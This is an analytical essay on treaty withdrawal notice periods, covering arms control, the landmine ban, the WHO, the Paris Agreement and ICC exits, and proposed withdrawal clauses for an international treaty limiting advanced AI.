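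New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the United States and Russia had used the one extension it allowed. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but no formal agreement followed. On the day the treaty expired, he dismissed an extension and called for a new treaty. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This promise came with no inspections or notice period, and no treaty still limited the two countries' strategic weapons.

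### An orderly transition or a formality

| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal notice | 13 December 2001 | 2 February 2019 | None |
| Party leaving or suspending declared itself free of obligations | 13 June 2002 | 2 February 2019 | February 2023, except for the numerical limits |
| Treaty ended | 13 June 2002 | 2 August 2019 | 5 February 2026, by expiry |
| Agreed in between | A cap on deployed warheads | Nothing | Nothing binding |
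| Effect on the outcome | Did not stop the exit, but made it easier for Russia to accept | None | None |

Of these cases, the ABM exit best fits the reading that notice gives rivals a predictable and calm transition, but there are other good explanations for the calm. Russia wanted closer relations with Washington at the time, and its existing missiles could defeat any defence the United States was likely to build soon. Its defence minister called the American defences "virtual". The first interceptor did not go into a silo at Fort Greely until July 2004, so Russia had more than two years to respond, most of them after the notice had run out. The calm also did not last indefinitely. In March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

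The INF Treaty had the same six-month notice period, yet each side announced on the first day of that period that it was suspending the treaty. Advance warning did not help much with New START either. Both governments had known the expiry date since 2021, five years ahead, and still had no replacement when the treaty expired.

On the other reading, notice was a formality because the decision was already fixed. No negotiation reversed any of these exits, and in 2002 the administration was awarding construction contracts long before the ABM Treaty ended. The INF Treaty is a less certain case. Russia never offered to destroy the missiles, so nobody learned whether the United States would have kept its promise to stay. It may not have, since Trump's officials also wanted to limit China, which the treaty did not bind.

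The waiting period can still matter when the decision to withdraw is fixed. The Pentagon delayed silo construction and a radar test in 2002, and it scheduled flight tests for after the treaty ended in 2019. The Europeans' 60-day delay also changed relations within NATO. Trump's announcement had dismayed allied governments in October 2018, but by February they supported the withdrawal and the alliance was preparing for a world without the treaty. The delay worked among allies, who wanted to keep a common position, while Russia and the United States only repeated their accusations.

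A government that has already decided to withdraw can also plan around a notice period. Outdoor construction at Fort Greely was possible for only about seven months of the year. Months before Bush gave notice, Gronlund and Wright calculated that he would have to do so in the autumn or winter if the Pentagon wanted to start building the silos the following spring or summer. He gave notice in mid-December, and the treaty ended in time for the building season.

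## Leaving the landmine ban because of a rival outside it

The missile treaties bound both rivals, but Russia never joined the Mine Ban Convention of 1997. In 2025 five of its European neighbours gave notice that they were leaving it so that they could use anti-personnel mines against a Russian invasion. They were the first members to withdraw since the convention entered into force in 1999. Ukraine, already at war, tried to suspend the convention instead.

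The convention's members are mostly partners who share the work of clearing mines and helping victims, and all of them benefit when fewer armies use mines. A member that leaves weakens this shared effort but seldom gains a military advantage over those that stay. The rival is outside the convention, and its conduct does not depend on how the members handle notice.

### Six months, or longer in wartime

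Under Article 20, as given in UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, a departing member must notify all other members, the UN Secretary-General as depositary, and the Security Council. It must fully explain its reasons but need not claim that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

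Whether a state is at war matters only on the last day of the six-month notice period. A state that gives notice during a war can leave on time if the war ends within six months, but a state that gives notice in peacetime stays bound if it is attacked in the sixth month and is still at war when the period ends. It does not matter who started the war. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025. A Russian attack on 26 December, one day before their withdrawals took effect, would have kept them under the ban for the whole war, but an attack on 28 December would not. Russia knew the date because the notices were public, and it also sits on the Security Council, which receives them.

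A member leaving the ban can do little to prepare during the notice period. The ban covers developing mines as well as stockpiling them, so even design work is unlawful in that period, whereas Japan's work on battleships before 1937 was lawful. The government can still plan and budget, but it is less clear whether the government may sign a contract for mines to be delivered after the period ends.

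Other members can also check what a departing state is doing. They can ask it to explain its conduct, and it must answer within 28 days. If the answer does not satisfy them, they can call a special meeting about four weeks later, and that meeting can send inspectors at 72 hours' notice. All of this would fit within the six-month notice period.

### The five notices

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced on 18 March 2025 that their countries would leave the Ottawa Treaty, and Finland decided to leave about two weeks later (Baltic Sentinel, *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*). Latvia's parliament approved withdrawal on 16 April by 66 votes to 14 (The Baltic Times, *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025), and Lithuania's did so in May (Free Press Journal, *Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially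 Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention*). Both parliaments had therefore decided before the notice period began.

The United Nations circulated the notices in documents titled *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland* (2025).

| State | Notice deposited | Withdrawal took effect | Restraint promised in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | All feasible precautions to protect civilians |
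| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Protection of civilians; efforts to neutralise unexploded ammunition and support victims |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Fences, warning signs and monitoring; records of mined areas; clearance once fighting stops |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | None |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Proportionate use and as little harm to civilians as possible |

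Lithuania has made the most specific promises, but they add little to its existing duties. It remains a party to an older protocol on the use of mines, which already requires much of what it promised.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia based its decision on "the assumption" that anti-personnel mines, combined with other weapons, could do much to slow an invasion, and Latvia said no alternative could replace them. Lithuania pointed out that Ukraine's membership had not stopped Russia from laying mines there. Finland wrote that it had to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare", but did not name Russia.

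Poland argued that hostile states could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". This is a strong argument about Russia but a weaker one about Belarus, which Poland also named as a threat. Belarus belongs to the convention and attended its annual meeting in December 2025, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). Belarus's membership would not stop Russian troops from bringing mines across its territory. But Poland can now lawfully lay mines along its border with Belarus, which would have to give six months' notice before it could lawfully do the same.

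### What the notice periods changed

Other members and campaigners used the time to appeal to the five governments. By 1 December at least 22 members, the UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates had expressed deep concern, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). At least 80,000 people had signed a petition. All five departing states attended the members' annual meeting, which opened in Geneva on 1 December. Latvia told the meeting the next day that its parliament had taken "a difficult decision" because regional security had deteriorated so much.

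No government revoked its notice. When the Baltic withdrawals took effect, MAG, a charity that clears mines, called on the three states to keep to the convention's norms as non-members. In June 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged all five states that had left to rejoin quickly (Diena.lt's *JT*), but none had rejoined by late November.

The five European states wanted nothing from the other members, who could not change the Russian conduct that had prompted the withdrawals and so had little to bargain with. By contrast, North Korea's notice in 1993 led to talks because North Korea wanted something from the United States.

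The notice periods probably delayed the new mines somewhat, but building the mines takes longer than the notice periods lasted. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found that Poland was moving to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers. Production could begin as early as the end of 2026 (Common Dreams, *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*), ten months after Poland left. Finland plans to start producing one million mines in 2028 (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026), about two years after its exit.

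Latvia and Lithuania have also indicated they intend to develop or acquire mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which mentions no such plan for Estonia. A campaigner quoted in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* says Lithuania has begun talks with Poland and Ukraine about production. Ukraine would breach the convention by producing or supplying the mines.

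A state that leaves the landmine ban without a stockpile is hardly better armed immediately after its exit. Latvia, for example, had destroyed all its mines by 2010. If war had broken out in January 2026, the Baltic states could have legally laid anti-personnel mines but would have needed to obtain them first. They would have been exposed largely because they had observed the ban on stockpiling for years, and a shorter notice period would have helped only slightly.

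The withdrawals also create a problem for allies still in the convention, which forbids members to help anyone use or produce mines. Three of those members, Britain, Canada and Germany, lead NATO forces in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania respectively. Polish officials have said Poland might export mines to allies, but members of the convention could not accept them. A notice period gives allied commanders time to work out which tasks their troops may no longer share.

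### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the ban

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy initially signed a decree putting into effect a decision of 29 June 2025 to leave the convention (EMPR.media's *Ukraine Withdraws from Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*). Under Article 20, the withdrawal could not have taken effect until the war with Russia ended. On 15 July parliament voted instead to suspend Ukraine's participation (Ukrainian Military Pages' *Ukraine Officially Halts Compliance with Anti-Personnel Mine Ban* (2025)). The suspension was to last until Russia's aggression had completely stopped (Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*). On 18 July Ukraine informed the United Nations that the suspension had begun the day before (United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025)).

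The Ukrainian law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). That article lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms what the state still has to do. Ukraine argued that Russia's full-scale invasion was such a change. But the mine ban convention has a special rule for members at war, so its drafters plainly had war in mind. Ukraine could reply that nobody in 1997 foresaw an invasion on this scale by a neighbour free to use mines, but the text makes no exception for large wars.

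Ukraine also cannot cite Russia's use of mines as a breach, because Russia is not a party to the Mine Ban Convention and has no obligations under it. When the United States suspended the INF Treaty, it could at least accuse Russia of violating that agreement. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* draws this contrast and adds that Ukraine could not have suspended the convention over a breach even if Russia had been a member. The Vienna Convention's rule on suspension after a breach does not apply to provisions that protect people under humanitarian treaties, so that one state's violations do not deprive civilians of protection from another.

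Ukraine also skipped the three months that Article 65 of the Vienna Convention normally gives other parties to object, although it could have pleaded special urgency. On 15 October, six days short of three months after the UN informed it of the suspension, Switzerland decided to object (Counter-IED Report's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention*). Tomiko Ichikawa, the convention's president that year, acknowledged Ukraine's severe security situation but expressed deep concern that the step could cause a further setback after the withdrawals (*Treaty President on the Statement by Ukraine*).

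At their December meeting, the members affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to engage further with them. Ukraine did not attend, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The members' shared reading of their own treaty is strong evidence of what it means, although the meeting was not a court. A Norwegian People's Aid representative warned that accepting the suspension would have "opened a back door" for other governments to set aside their obligations in wartime, according to the organisation's *States Parties Affirm*.

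Ukraine was still legally bound in November 2026, in the view of Human Rights Watch, but it was acquiring, producing and using new anti-personnel mines, some of them dropped from drones. It had been in breach since long before the suspension because it had not destroyed its old stockpile. In late 2024 the United States, which never joined the convention, had also announced that it would send Ukraine banned mines.

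The wartime rule thus kept Ukraine a member without controlling what it did. Ukraine's membership may still matter after the war, because its duties to clear mined land and destroy stocks continue and it would not have to rejoin. Until then, other members have few penalties they would want to impose. The National reports that Ukraine received 28 per cent of the world's mine-action funding in 2025, but cutting that money would mainly harm the civilians the convention protects.

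### Leaving before a war or during one

Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, accused the five governments of "remarkably bad faith" in a statement quoted by Mines Action Canada. She argued that humanitarian treaties exist to limit how states fight, so a state that leaves when war looks possible abandons its promise just as it begins to matter. The same objection applies to a clause that allows quick exit in a crisis, because other members could rely on the promise only when nobody was tempted to break it.

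The governments' best answer is Ukraine's experience. Ukraine was still a member when Russia invaded, and after that it could not lawfully leave. None of the five governments gave the wartime rule as a reason for withdrawing in its notice, but the rule gives any member that fears attack a reason to leave early. The convention may therefore have lost members that would have stayed if they could have left later. Members of a treaty on advanced AI might face a similar choice if a country outside it were catching up.

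Removing the wartime rule would not have helped the five much unless they could also have kept mines in reserve. A state that left on the first day of a war would still have to make or import mines while fighting. Allowing members to keep stocks would solve that problem, but it would undo one of the convention's main achievements, the destruction of more than 55 million mines.

How much the delay harms a departing state also depends on whether the mines are useful. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International told reporters in Warsaw that nobody had produced data during Poland's withdrawal to show that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian forces in Ukraine (Portal Obronny). According to the same article, military experts credit successive belts of obstacles. The mines' usefulness remains unsettled, because Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania want to combine them with other defences, and the value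 of one part of a barrier is hard to measure separately.

Campaigners also cite casualties. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024, and 84 per cent of them were civilians. These figures are a reason to ban mines, but they cannot measure the effect of the withdrawals, because the first took effect four days before the year ended. Most of the increase came from Syria, which is not a member. Casualties there rose by more than half as refugees returned to mined areas, The National reports.

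Lebanon joined the convention in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory. Matúšů (2026), in *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, told members that this showed no exceptional circumstances could justify using mines. Lebanon's decision does show that a government can accept the ban while fighting continues. Lebanon also accepted a tighter commitment than a peacetime member does, because under Article 20 it cannot leave until the conflict ends. Its decision is weaker evidence about Finland or Poland, whose armies are planning to stop a large land invasion and believe that mines would help.

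## Notice among partners: health, climate and the International Criminal Court

Members of the landmine convention had six months to persuade the five departing states to stay, but persuaded none of them. Governments have also given one year's notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), the Paris Agreement and the International Criminal Court, and some later cancelled their notices. The members of these bodies are mostly partners, so those that stay have good reason to welcome a change of mind.

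### Two American notices to the World Health Organization

The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid its dues in full for the organisation's current fiscal year. The World Health Assembly, in which all members vote, unanimously recognised the ratification. The British delegate saw no point in denying that the ratification was conditional, according to *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026) points out that no other member has such a right.

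President Trump halted funding to the WHO in April 2020, accusing it of mismanaging the pandemic and depending too much on China. His administration gave notice of withdrawal on 6 July, to take effect a year later. *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (Salaam-Blyther, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) describes how the administration began to disengage. In September the State Department redirected $62.2 million in unpaid dues to the UN's regular budget and announced that American health officials on loan to the WHO would come home or move to other posts. It also promised up to $108 million for selected work, including polio eradication and immunisation.

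Joe Biden won the November election and retracted the notice on 20 January 2021, the day he took office, with 167 days left. He needed only a short letter, which the United Nations' *United States of America* (2021) reproduces. If the withdrawal had already taken effect, Congress might have claimed a say in whether the country could rejoin, as Salaam-Blyther and colleagues had warned.

The WHO had reason to use the reprieve to reduce its dependence on its largest donor. In 2018–19 membership dues covered only 17 per cent of its budget, and the rest came from voluntary contributions that governments could stop at any time. In January 2021 its Executive Board set up a working group on financing, and in May 2022 members agreed to raise dues in stages until they covered half of the base budget. WHO officials had complained about voluntary funding for years, so it is hard to say how much the American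 notice contributed to the decision. The increases had barely begun when Trump returned to office.

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed an executive order to leave the WHO. The order also revoked Biden's retraction of the 2020 notice. The United States could have counted the days that ran before the retraction, as North Korea did in 2003, and argued that only 167 days of notice remained. Instead it gave a new notice, which the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records as made on 22 January 2025, to take effect on 22 January 2026.

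### How the WHO used the second year

Within weeks of the notice, the Executive Board proposed cutting the 2026–27 base budget from $5.3 billion to $4.9 billion, VOV World reported. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a budget of $4.2 billion and raised membership dues by 20 per cent. The organisation laid off nearly a quarter of its staff, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* (2026).

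The cuts totalled $1.1 billion, close to what the WHO had lost. The United States had contributed over $1 billion in 2022–23, about a fifth of the budget, according to Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw*. In February 2026 the WHO was still 15 per cent short of the smaller budget, with gaps in areas such as emergency preparedness and antimicrobial resistance.

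The notice arrived four months before the Assembly settled the next two-year budget, so members could plan for that whole period without American money. But the American government's own account, CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), confirms that the United States stopped funding the WHO and withdrew all its personnel during the notice year. The WHO therefore had almost no warning that its largest donor would stop paying, even though it had twelve months' notice that the donor's membership would end. A notice period protects partners who pool money only if the departing member keeps paying, and the WHO could not make the United States pay.

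The WHO did not decide within the notice year whether the exit would be valid. In 2025 its director-general proposed that the Executive Board and the Assembly consider the matter in 2026 (WHO, 2025). By the time the board met in February 2026, the notice period had ended and the United States had declared itself out. The United States also had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May*.

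In May 2026 the Assembly agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remained unpaid, a penalty that makes sense only for a member. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that the United States had not met the terms it set itself in 1948 and that the WHO would still consider it a member until it paid. The legal argument is sound, but it has had little practical effect. The American delegation stayed away from the Assembly, and each year of membership adds dues that Washington is unlikely to pay.

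The same Assembly also left Argentina's status open. Argentina had announced that it was leaving, and because it had reserved no right to do so, it relied on the default rules of the Vienna Convention. Paraguay wanted the Assembly to recognise the exit, while a group led by Norway preferred to leave the matter ambiguous. As a compromise, the Assembly took note of Argentina's communication and concluded that no further action was desirable for now (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*).

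There was a precedent for this in 1949 and 1950, when seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave and the WHO listed them as inactive. They came back a few years later after paying a fraction of their arrears, without having to join again. Among partners, this approach makes it easy for a state to return and carries little risk. Governments also left North Korea's status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty unclear, but that left open whether a state building a bomb was breaking the treaty. Argentina's absence from the WHO poses no such threat to other states.

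### The Paris Agreement and the American electoral calendar

The Paris Agreement's lock-in and notice periods kept the United States a party until 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. Biden took office eleven weeks later. If the withdrawal had still been pending, he could have revoked the notice, as he did with the WHO. Instead he had to deposit a new acceptance, which he did on his first day, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021 after 107 days outside.

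The lock-in accounted for most of the delay. Without it, Trump could have given notice when he announced the decision in June 2017, and the United States could have left in June 2018, 29 months earlier than it did. How much the other parties gained from those 29 months is less clear. Trump said in his 2017 announcement that the United States would immediately stop carrying out the non-binding parts of the agreement, including its emissions target and its payments to the Green Climate Fund. He could do this lawfully because the agreement does not oblige a party to meet its target. The American delegation did keep its seat in the negotiations.

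Trump gave a second notice of withdrawal on 27 January 2025. Article 28, as quoted in the United Nations' notification of this exit, *United States of America* (2025), counts the three-year lock-in from the date the agreement entered into force "for a Party". On a plain reading, the American lock-in restarted when the country rejoined and ended in February 2024. Trump declared in his executive order that the United States would consider its withdrawal effective as soon as it gave notice, but the UN recorded the usual one-year notice period, and the exit took effect on 27 January 2026.

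Whether a new American president can revoke a predecessor's one-year notice depends on when it was given. A notice given in the first three years of a four-year term expires before a successor takes office. The WHO notice of July 2020 came in the last year of a term, so the next president could still revoke it, but the notices of January 2025 came in the first week. On 27 February 2026 the United States formally notified the UN that it was leaving the climate convention of 1992, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026)), so only Trump could revoke the notice in time.

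The convention may also be harder to rejoin than the Paris Agreement was. The Senate approved it in 1992, but CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that nobody has settled whether a later president could rejoin without a new vote. It adds that presidents who leave and rejoin agreements at will make American foreign relations unstable. Other governments have seen this pattern under Paris, which the United States left, rejoined and left again within six years. A notice period does little about this instability, because it spaces out the changes but leaves each new president free to make them.

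### Notices to the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Under Article 127 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, a member state withdraws by writing to the UN Secretary-General. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the letter arrives, unless the state chooses a later date in the letter.

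Three African governments gave notice in 2016: South Africa on 19 October, Burundi on 27 October and Gambia on 10 November. Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election three weeks later, and his successor, Adama Barrow, revoked the notice on 10 February 2017.

On 22 February 2017, the High Court in Pretoria ruled that South Africa's government could not give notice without parliament's prior approval, and ordered it to revoke the notice. The one-year notice period had given the court time to rule before the withdrawal took effect. The government revoked the notice the following month, though Jacob Zuma was still president and still wanted to leave. In December 2017 the government sought parliament's approval by introducing a withdrawal bill, but parliament never passed it.

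Burundi left on schedule, but the notice period gave the court's judges time to authorise an investigation into killings and torture there. They did so on 25 October 2017, two days before the withdrawal took effect, and kept the decision secret until November to protect witnesses. The Philippines gave notice on 17 March 2018, about five weeks after the court's prosecutor began examining deaths in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs, and left a year later. The court can still try crimes committed in a country while that country was a member. In March 2025 the Philippine government, by then under Ferdinand Marcos Jr, arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague, although the country had not rejoined the court.

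Leaders who fear prosecution are like the opportunists a notice period is supposed to restrain, because they want to escape a rule just as it begins to bind them. The one-year delay worked against both governments because the remaining partners had an institution that could act on its own during that time. By contrast, the UN Security Council had three months to respond to North Korea's exit in 2003 and did almost nothing.

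### Hungary stays with four days left

Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, announced in April 2025 that his country would leave the International Criminal Court. He was hosting Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, who was subject to an arrest warrant from the court. Hungary gave formal notice on 2 June, according to the United Nations' *Hungary* (2025). The Assembly of States Parties, which represents the court's members, reported that its president had expressed regret.

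Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party about seven weeks before Hungary's withdrawal was due to take effect. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Road Back to the Rule of Law Runs Through the ICC* (2026) urged Magyar to act quickly, because Hungary would otherwise become the only EU member outside the court. On 27 May, parliament used an emergency procedure to pass a law revoking the withdrawal, by 133 votes to 37 with five abstentions. Tisza cast all the votes in favour, and Fidesz and its allies voted against (*Hungarian Parliament has revoked country's withdrawal from International Criminal Court*). The law came into force on 29 May (XpatLoop's *New Gov't Reversing Hungary's Withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026)), and the government revoked the notice the same day, four days before it would have taken effect (the United Nations' *Hungary*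 (2026)).

Under a six-month notice period like the Mine Ban Convention's, Hungary would have left the court in December 2025, four months before the election. The longer period kept Hungary in, although Orbán could have avoided this by giving notice in April 2025, when he announced the decision.

The campaign group No Peace Without Justice (NPWJ, 2026) had welcomed Hungary's exit on the ground that a state unwilling to arrest fugitives should not enjoy the privileges of membership. It was equally pleased when the new government reversed the decision. The group's earlier reasoning points to a drawback of long notice, since a member that already ignores the rules keeps its vote for another year.

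Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced jointly on 22 September 2025 that they were leaving the court with immediate effect. Article 127 does not allow immediate withdrawal. Each state must write to the Secretary-General and remains a member for a year afterwards. Even if all three had delivered their letters on the day of the announcement, they would have remained bound until 22 September 2026. None of the three juntas faced an election that might have produced a government willing to revoke the withdrawal.

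### Why a right to revoke matters

Neither the Rome Statute nor Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union mentions revoking a notice of withdrawal. After Britain gave notice under Article 50 on 29 March 2017, a group of mostly Scottish politicians, including Andy Wightman, went to court to find out whether it could still revoke that notice. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Wightman* on 10 December 2018 that Britain could do so unilaterally until a withdrawal agreement came into force or, if there was none, until the two-year period and any extension had ended.

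The EU's Council and Commission had argued that a state should need the other members' unanimous consent to revoke its notice. Otherwise, they feared, a state could revoke just before the deadline and give notice again, gaining another two years to bargain. The court replied that a state gives notice of an "intention" to leave, which can change. It added that letting the other members veto a revocation could force a state out against its will.

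Under the court's conditions, a state must revoke in writing, after a decision that follows its own constitution, and the revocation must be "unequivocal and unconditional". The state then keeps its membership on unchanged terms. North Korea's 1993 suspension, which was to last "as long as it considers necessary", would have failed this test. The conditions do not fully address the Council and Commission's concern, because a government could sincerely decide to stay and then decide to leave a year later. The ruling also interprets only EU law, though the judges noted that it was consistent with the Vienna Convention's rule on revocation.

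The right to revoke a withdrawal notice matters most when rejoining would be hard. To rejoin the EU, Britain would have needed a new accession treaty approved by every member, and it might have lost its budget rebate and its exemptions from EU policies. Hungary would have had to ratify the Rome Statute again. By contrast, the United States could rejoin the Paris Agreement by submitting one document and waiting thirty days, so revoking its notice would have spared it little more than 107 days outside the agreement.

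Britain never used the right. It replaced its prime minister, extended the deadline three times and held a general election before leaving on 31 January 2020.

### Changing the government or changing its mind

A new leader does not always reverse a predecessor's decision to leave, as an earlier American withdrawal from the International Labour Organization (ILO) shows. The ILO, which sets labour standards, requires members to give two years' notice and pay all dues before leaving. The Ford administration gave notice in November 1975, complaining that the organisation had become politicised. Accounts conflict on whether the United States then left, but official records show that it did. President Carter announced the end of American membership on 1 November 1977, and the ILO lists the United States as a member until 1977 and again from 1980.

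Carter had taken office ten months before the notice ran out and could have revoked it. He went ahead with the withdrawal because American unions and employers still wanted to leave and the ILO had not made the changes they demanded. He reconsidered only after the United States had left and the ILO had lost a quarter of its budget. The country returned in February 1980, after he judged that the organisation had improved.

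| Notice | Given | Outcome | New leader during the notice period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ILO | November 1975 | Left November 1977 | Yes, and he went ahead |
| South Africa, Criminal Court | 19 October 2016 | Revoked 7 March 2017 | No, a court ordered it |
| Burundi, Criminal Court | 27 October 2016 | Left 27 October 2017 | No |
| Gambia, Criminal Court | 10 November 2016 | Revoked 10 February 2017 | Yes |
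| Britain, European Union | 29 March 2017 | Left 31 January 2020 | Yes, from the same party |
| Philippines, Criminal Court | 17 March 2018 | Left 17 March 2019 | No |
| United States, Paris | 4 November 2019 | Left 4 November 2020 | No |
| United States, WHO | 6 July 2020 | Revoked 20 January 2021 | Yes |
| United States, WHO | 22 January 2025 | Ran out 22 January 2026, disputed by the WHO | No |
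| United States, Paris | 27 January 2025 | Left 27 January 2026 | No |
| Hungary, Criminal Court | 2 June 2025 | Revoked 29 May 2026 | Yes |

No government in the table revoked its own notice by choice. Barrow, Biden and Magyar revoked notices that their opponents had given, and Zuma's government revoked its own under a court order. Partners made many appeals, as when the WHO's director-general asked Washington to reconsider in February 2025, but none seems to have changed a government's mind after it gave notice. A year's delay is therefore better understood as a chance for voters and judges to intervene than as time for a government to reconsider.

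The table leaves out any government that its partners talked out of withdrawing before it gave notice. Persuading a government at that stage may be easier than changing its mind after it has publicly committed to leaving.

### What leaving costs later

A government that leaves may also find its former partners less willing to join it in other agreements. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) tested this on the multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2010. The working-paper version counts 2,579 treaties, 74,255 ratifications and 572 cases in which one state left while others stayed. Schmidt used only the 222 exits that were the first from their treaty, because one departure tends to prompt others.

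He measured cooperation by counting how many of the leaver's existing treaties each state ratified per year. He then compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it, matching them on trade, democracy, power and past cooperation with the leaver. Over seven years, the members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties than the comparison group. States outside the abandoned treaty did not change their behaviour, so the exit apparently did not damage the leaver's reputation more widely.

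The effect is modest. Schmidt estimates that the members of an average treaty, about 25 states, would together make 339 ratifications over the seven years instead of 368, or roughly one fewer each. The fall was larger when a major power left or the treaty had many members, and exits from economic and security treaties did more to reduce cooperation on other subjects.

Replacing the leader does not seem to repair the damage, which was about the same whether or not the departing state changed leaders in the following six years. France was an exception. After it left a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966, its allies joined fewer treaties with it until President de Gaulle died in 1970, and by 1972 they had returned to their earlier rate. If the average holds for the United States, Biden's return to the Paris Agreement would not have fully restored other members' willingness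 to join new treaties with the country.

The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same path had nobody left. Schmidt found no consistent sign that members pulled back before an exit, which makes it less likely that relations were already failing. He could not measure how much each member cared about the abandoned treaty, and states that cared more may differ in other ways too.

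He does not compare long notice periods with short ones, although the loss of goodwill he measures includes the notice period, because he dates each exit from the formal announcement. He also cannot show whether partners punish a state more for leaving without the required notice, because only two of the 222 exits broke the treaty's own timetable. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees in 2003, and China gave none of the six months' notice it owed the International Rice Commission.

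The evidence is also most limited for the agreements most like a pact between rivals. Only nine of the exits were from security treaties, and treaties with fewer than 19 members showed no statistically significant fall in cooperation.

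## Withdrawal terms in draft treaties on advanced AI

No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may be, but researchers have proposed terms for one, including how members could withdraw. One proposal requires twelve months' notice, which is meant to control a member that leaves. Another requires only four months, so that members can respond to a country that never joined.

Governments have already adopted a binding AI treaty with a different aim, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024 and requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 35, a party may withdraw at any time, without giving reasons, by notifying the Council's Secretary General. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice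 was received, so a notice received on 10 January 2027 would take effect on 1 May.

A state that left this convention would gain little advantage over those that stayed, because the convention does not limit how powerful its members' AI systems can be. A short, standard withdrawal clause is enough for such an agreement among partners. The clause would matter much more in a treaty that stopped rivals from building more capable AI.

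### Twelve months' notice and the loss of the chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the most complete draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. It would also restrict research into more efficient training. Members could keep using AI chips, but any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

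Article XV has a supreme-interests clause that lets a member withdraw after giving the coalition's technical body twelve months' notice. During those months, the member must help the coalition certify that the member will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or send them abroad to a place the coalition's Executive Council approves.

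The former member also remains exposed to "Protective Actions" under Article XII. If there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, others may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

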